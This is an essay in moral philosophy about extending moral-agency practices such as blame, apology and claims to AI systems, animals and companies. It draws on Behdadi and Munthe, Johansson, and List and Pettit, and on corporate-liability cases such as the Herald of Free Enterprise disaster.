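Behdadi and Munthe would stop asking what makes an artificial system a moral agent and ask instead how, and how far, people should include such systems in practices that normally assume moral agency. They point out that we could discuss this without using the term "moral agent". Fitzpatrick gave similar advice about the word "moral" in animal research, but he wanted scientists to study particular capacities, while Behdadi and Munthe want an ethical debate about what people should do.

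Inclusion can come in degrees. Behdadi and Munthe mention John Sullins's suggestion that we regard some machines as we regard dogs bred and trained for particular tasks, and Sven Nyholm's idea that humans and machines that work together could share responsibility. They suggest comparing a machine that keeps learning to a growing child. Suppose an AI agent that schedules a hospital's operations wrongly cancels one. The staff might ask the agent to explain the decision and put it right, while the hospital apologises and pays compensation. This would include the agent in only one part of the practice.

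One reason to consider such arrangements is the "responsibility gap". If a machine learns to do things its makers could not have predicted, blaming them may seem unfair, and if nobody can blame the machine either, nobody is responsible. Some philosophers propose that the people involved agree to take responsibility. Behdadi and Munthe see a difficulty with this if blame depends on who deserves it. A woman who volunteers to take the blame for a theft does not make the thief innocent. Likewise, if a machine really were blameworthy, a volunteer would not remove its share of the blame. But a hospital can still promise to compensate patients, whoever deserves the blame.

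They also describe what they call a demarcation problem. Any rule that excludes machines from our practices may also exclude some humans who should be included, and a rule broad enough to include all those humans may admit machines that have no similar claim. For example, requiring participants to explain themselves in words would exclude a man who has lost his speech after a stroke and admit many chatbots.

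Behdadi and Munthe say they don't know how serious this problem is. It is most serious if one rule has to govern every form of inclusion. The man can show by gestures that he regrets knocking over a neighbour's fence, which gives us reason to accept his apology. A rule about apologies could require signs of regret in any form, while a rule about who may sign a contract could require something else. Some cases would still be hard, but deciding one would no longer settle every form of inclusion.

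### Johansson's robots

In *The Functional Morality of Robots*, Johansson (2010) argues that we should use the same criteria for robots as for humans. We judge whether people are moral agents from their behaviour and the reasons they give, so if a robot passes a moral version of the Turing test, we should hold it morally responsible. She thinks we cannot decide who really understands a moral situation and who only manipulates symbols. Her examples include a human mind transferred into a computer, and aliens who are in fact robots.

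Suppose TJ, an alien, has lived next door for twenty years, kept promises, apologised for mistakes and sometimes forgiven ours. One day a doctor finds circuits where she expected a brain. It would be strange to conclude at once that TJ had only malfunctioned and never broken a promise.

Even if we use the same criterion for humans and robots, the same behaviour can be weaker evidence in a robot, since a language model may only be copying human apologies. Twenty years of keeping promises when doing so required sacrifice would be much harder to explain as copying, so Johansson's proposal is most convincing where the signs are varied, require sacrifice and are spread over time.

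### Whether "should we treat it as one?" answers "is it one?"

Behdadi and Munthe prefer to read Johansson as advising us to treat such a machine as if it had the relevant capacities, while leaving the nature of those capacities open. On this reading, we can use her proposal to decide how to treat the machine, but it cannot guarantee that the machine is a moral agent. It could do so only if having the capacities meant nothing more than showing the observable signs, and then the "as if" would be unnecessary.

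Parents treat children as responsible before they fully are. A father may hold his daughter to a promise that she only half understands, because this is how she will learn what promises are. Strawson describes the upbringing of children as a compromise between the objective attitude and full moral attitudes, in which "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances". It can be partly right to treat the daughter as responsible even though she is not yet fully so. Treating her this way also helps her become responsible, which is a reason to include a being that can learn from such treatment.

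Someone can also be a moral agent even though it may not be our place to hold them to account. As the Stanford entry points out, we may judge that a stranger is mistreating a relative and still have good reasons not to intervene.

How much the questions differ depends on what kind of fact moral agency is. Torrance (2014) contrasts a realist view, on which moral status is an objective property, with a social-relational view, on which it depends on what people attribute or agree to. He defends realism, chiefly about moral patients, and ties their status to the ability to feel satisfaction or suffering. This is persuasive for patients, because whether an animal is in pain does not depend on what its owners agree.

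Moral agency is more plausibly a partly social status, since making or breaking a promise requires someone to whom the promise is made. But agreement can create a role without creating the abilities it requires. For example, the role of goalkeeper exists only because of the rules of football, but a goalkeeper still needs to be able to see the ball.

Behdadi's thesis recommends treating moral agency as a question about what should be the case instead of a purely theoretical question about what is. This is sensible advice for a hospital that has to decide what to do about its scheduling agent. But some of the reasons for including a being depend on facts about it. Criticising the agent is pointless if it cannot change its behaviour in response, and punishing it is probably pointless and unfair if it cannot understand a penalty.

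### Who has to justify the boundary

Existing practices deserve some trust because people have had time to discover their faults, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to change who is included. But an existing boundary can also be the result of prejudice, and then its age does not justify it. In the American South before the Civil War, for example, courts held enslaved people responsible for crimes and punished them, but generally did not let them testify against white people.

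This example also shows that participation includes making claims on others as well as being held to account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Behdadi's later suggestion that household animals may be "moral claimants and defendants" in practices they share with humans, though perhaps they should less often be defendants, because humans have so much more power. A dog that protests when its owner breaks a routine is making something like a claim, and we can take the protest seriously without blaming the dog.

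Behdadi and Munthe propose a precautionary default that, if we have to make mistakes, we should include beings that are not moral agents rather than exclude beings that are. This is doubtful as a general rule, since a being we wrongly include may suffer undeserved punishment. It is much more plausible as a rule for deciding whose claims to hear. If TJ complains that a neighbour has cheated, we lose little by listening. It would be unreasonable to demand that TJ first prove a right to be heard, because TJ could offer the proof only to someone who was listening.

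The burden of proof therefore returns, but who bears it depends on the response. Anyone who refuses to hear a being that appears to be making a complaint should justify the refusal, and anyone who wants to punish it should justify the punishment with strong evidence that it could have understood and followed the norm it broke. Neither can appeal to a general presumption about moral agents.

### Companies

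The law began to hold companies responsible before philosophers had agreed on whether a company can be a moral agent. In 1909 the United States Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the New York Central railroad for paying illegal rebates on shipments of sugar. The railroad objected that a fine would punish its innocent shareholders. The court replied that corporations now conducted most business, and that the law could not control them effectively if they were immune. It attributed the employees' intentions to the company without asking whether a company has a mind.

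Seventy years later, the philosopher Peter French argued that companies are moral agents in their own right. A company has what he called an internal decision structure, which includes a chart of who decides what and rules for recognising a decision as the company's. When executives follow this structure, their votes and signatures also count as the company acting for its own reasons. An executive might vote for a merger to please a friend, while the company merges to expand, as its policy requires.

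Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more exact argument in *Group Agency* (2011), which shows how a group's judgement can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose the three directors of a ferry company must decide whether to fit warning lights. They agree that the company should fit them only if the danger is serious and the lights would prevent it.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the lights prevent it? | Should the company fit them? |
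|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote only on the last question, the company will not fit the lights, even though a majority accepts each reason for fitting them. To be consistent, the company can adopt a rule that the directors vote on each reason and the results settle the decision. It will then fit the lights, against the judgement of two of its three directors. List and Pettit conclude that we cannot always infer a company's judgements from those of its members. They argue that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgements about the options, and has the control needed to choose between them.

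The philosopher Manuel Velasquez had rejected French's argument in 1983. He held that people are morally responsible for acts they originate through their own intentions and bodily movements, and that a company has no mind or body with which to do this. He also feared that blaming companies would let the guilty people inside them escape. David Rönnegard, in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015), likewise denies that companies can form the kind of intentions that moral agency requires. Either could say that the ferry company's directors chose the voting rule and that people, not the company, will install the lights.

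The disagreement became pressing in March 1987, when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain had no light on the bridge to show that they were open. Managers had dismissed requests for such lights. The official inquiry found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. But a manslaughter prosecution collapsed in 1990 because English law required prosecutors to identify a senior individual who embodied the company and was personally guilty.

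List and Pettit use this case to argue that if we hold only individuals responsible, we may leave a shortfall of responsibility for what they do together. Velasquez could reply that the managers who dismissed the requests were to blame, and that the law should have been better at holding them liable. In 2007, without having to decide between French and Velasquez, Parliament passed a law that lets a jury convict a company because of how its senior managers organised its activities.

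The history of corporate liability is good evidence that we can extend some form of responsibility to a new kind of being without first agreeing on a criterion. Legislators and judges could defend the extension by what it would achieve, and critics could object that it was unfair to shareholders. Later lawmakers could change the rules when they worked badly.

But corporate liability does not show that companies are moral agents. Someone who agrees with Velasquez can support heavy fines because they make the people who run companies more careful. French and his successors, who defended corporate moral agency, looked for features of companies, such as decision structures and control, that would make blame appropriate, rather than relying only on the fact that courts convict companies.

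Companies are also a poor model for some of the other candidates. A company contains human moral agents who can understand a charge, answer it in court and change how the company works. It also has money to pay compensation. A gorilla has neither advantage, and an AI system would have its own money only if the law allowed it. Wrongly treating a company as a moral agent may lead to a fine that is unfair to its shareholders, but the company itself feels nothing. Caging a gorilla as punishment hurts the gorilla, whether or not it could have known better.
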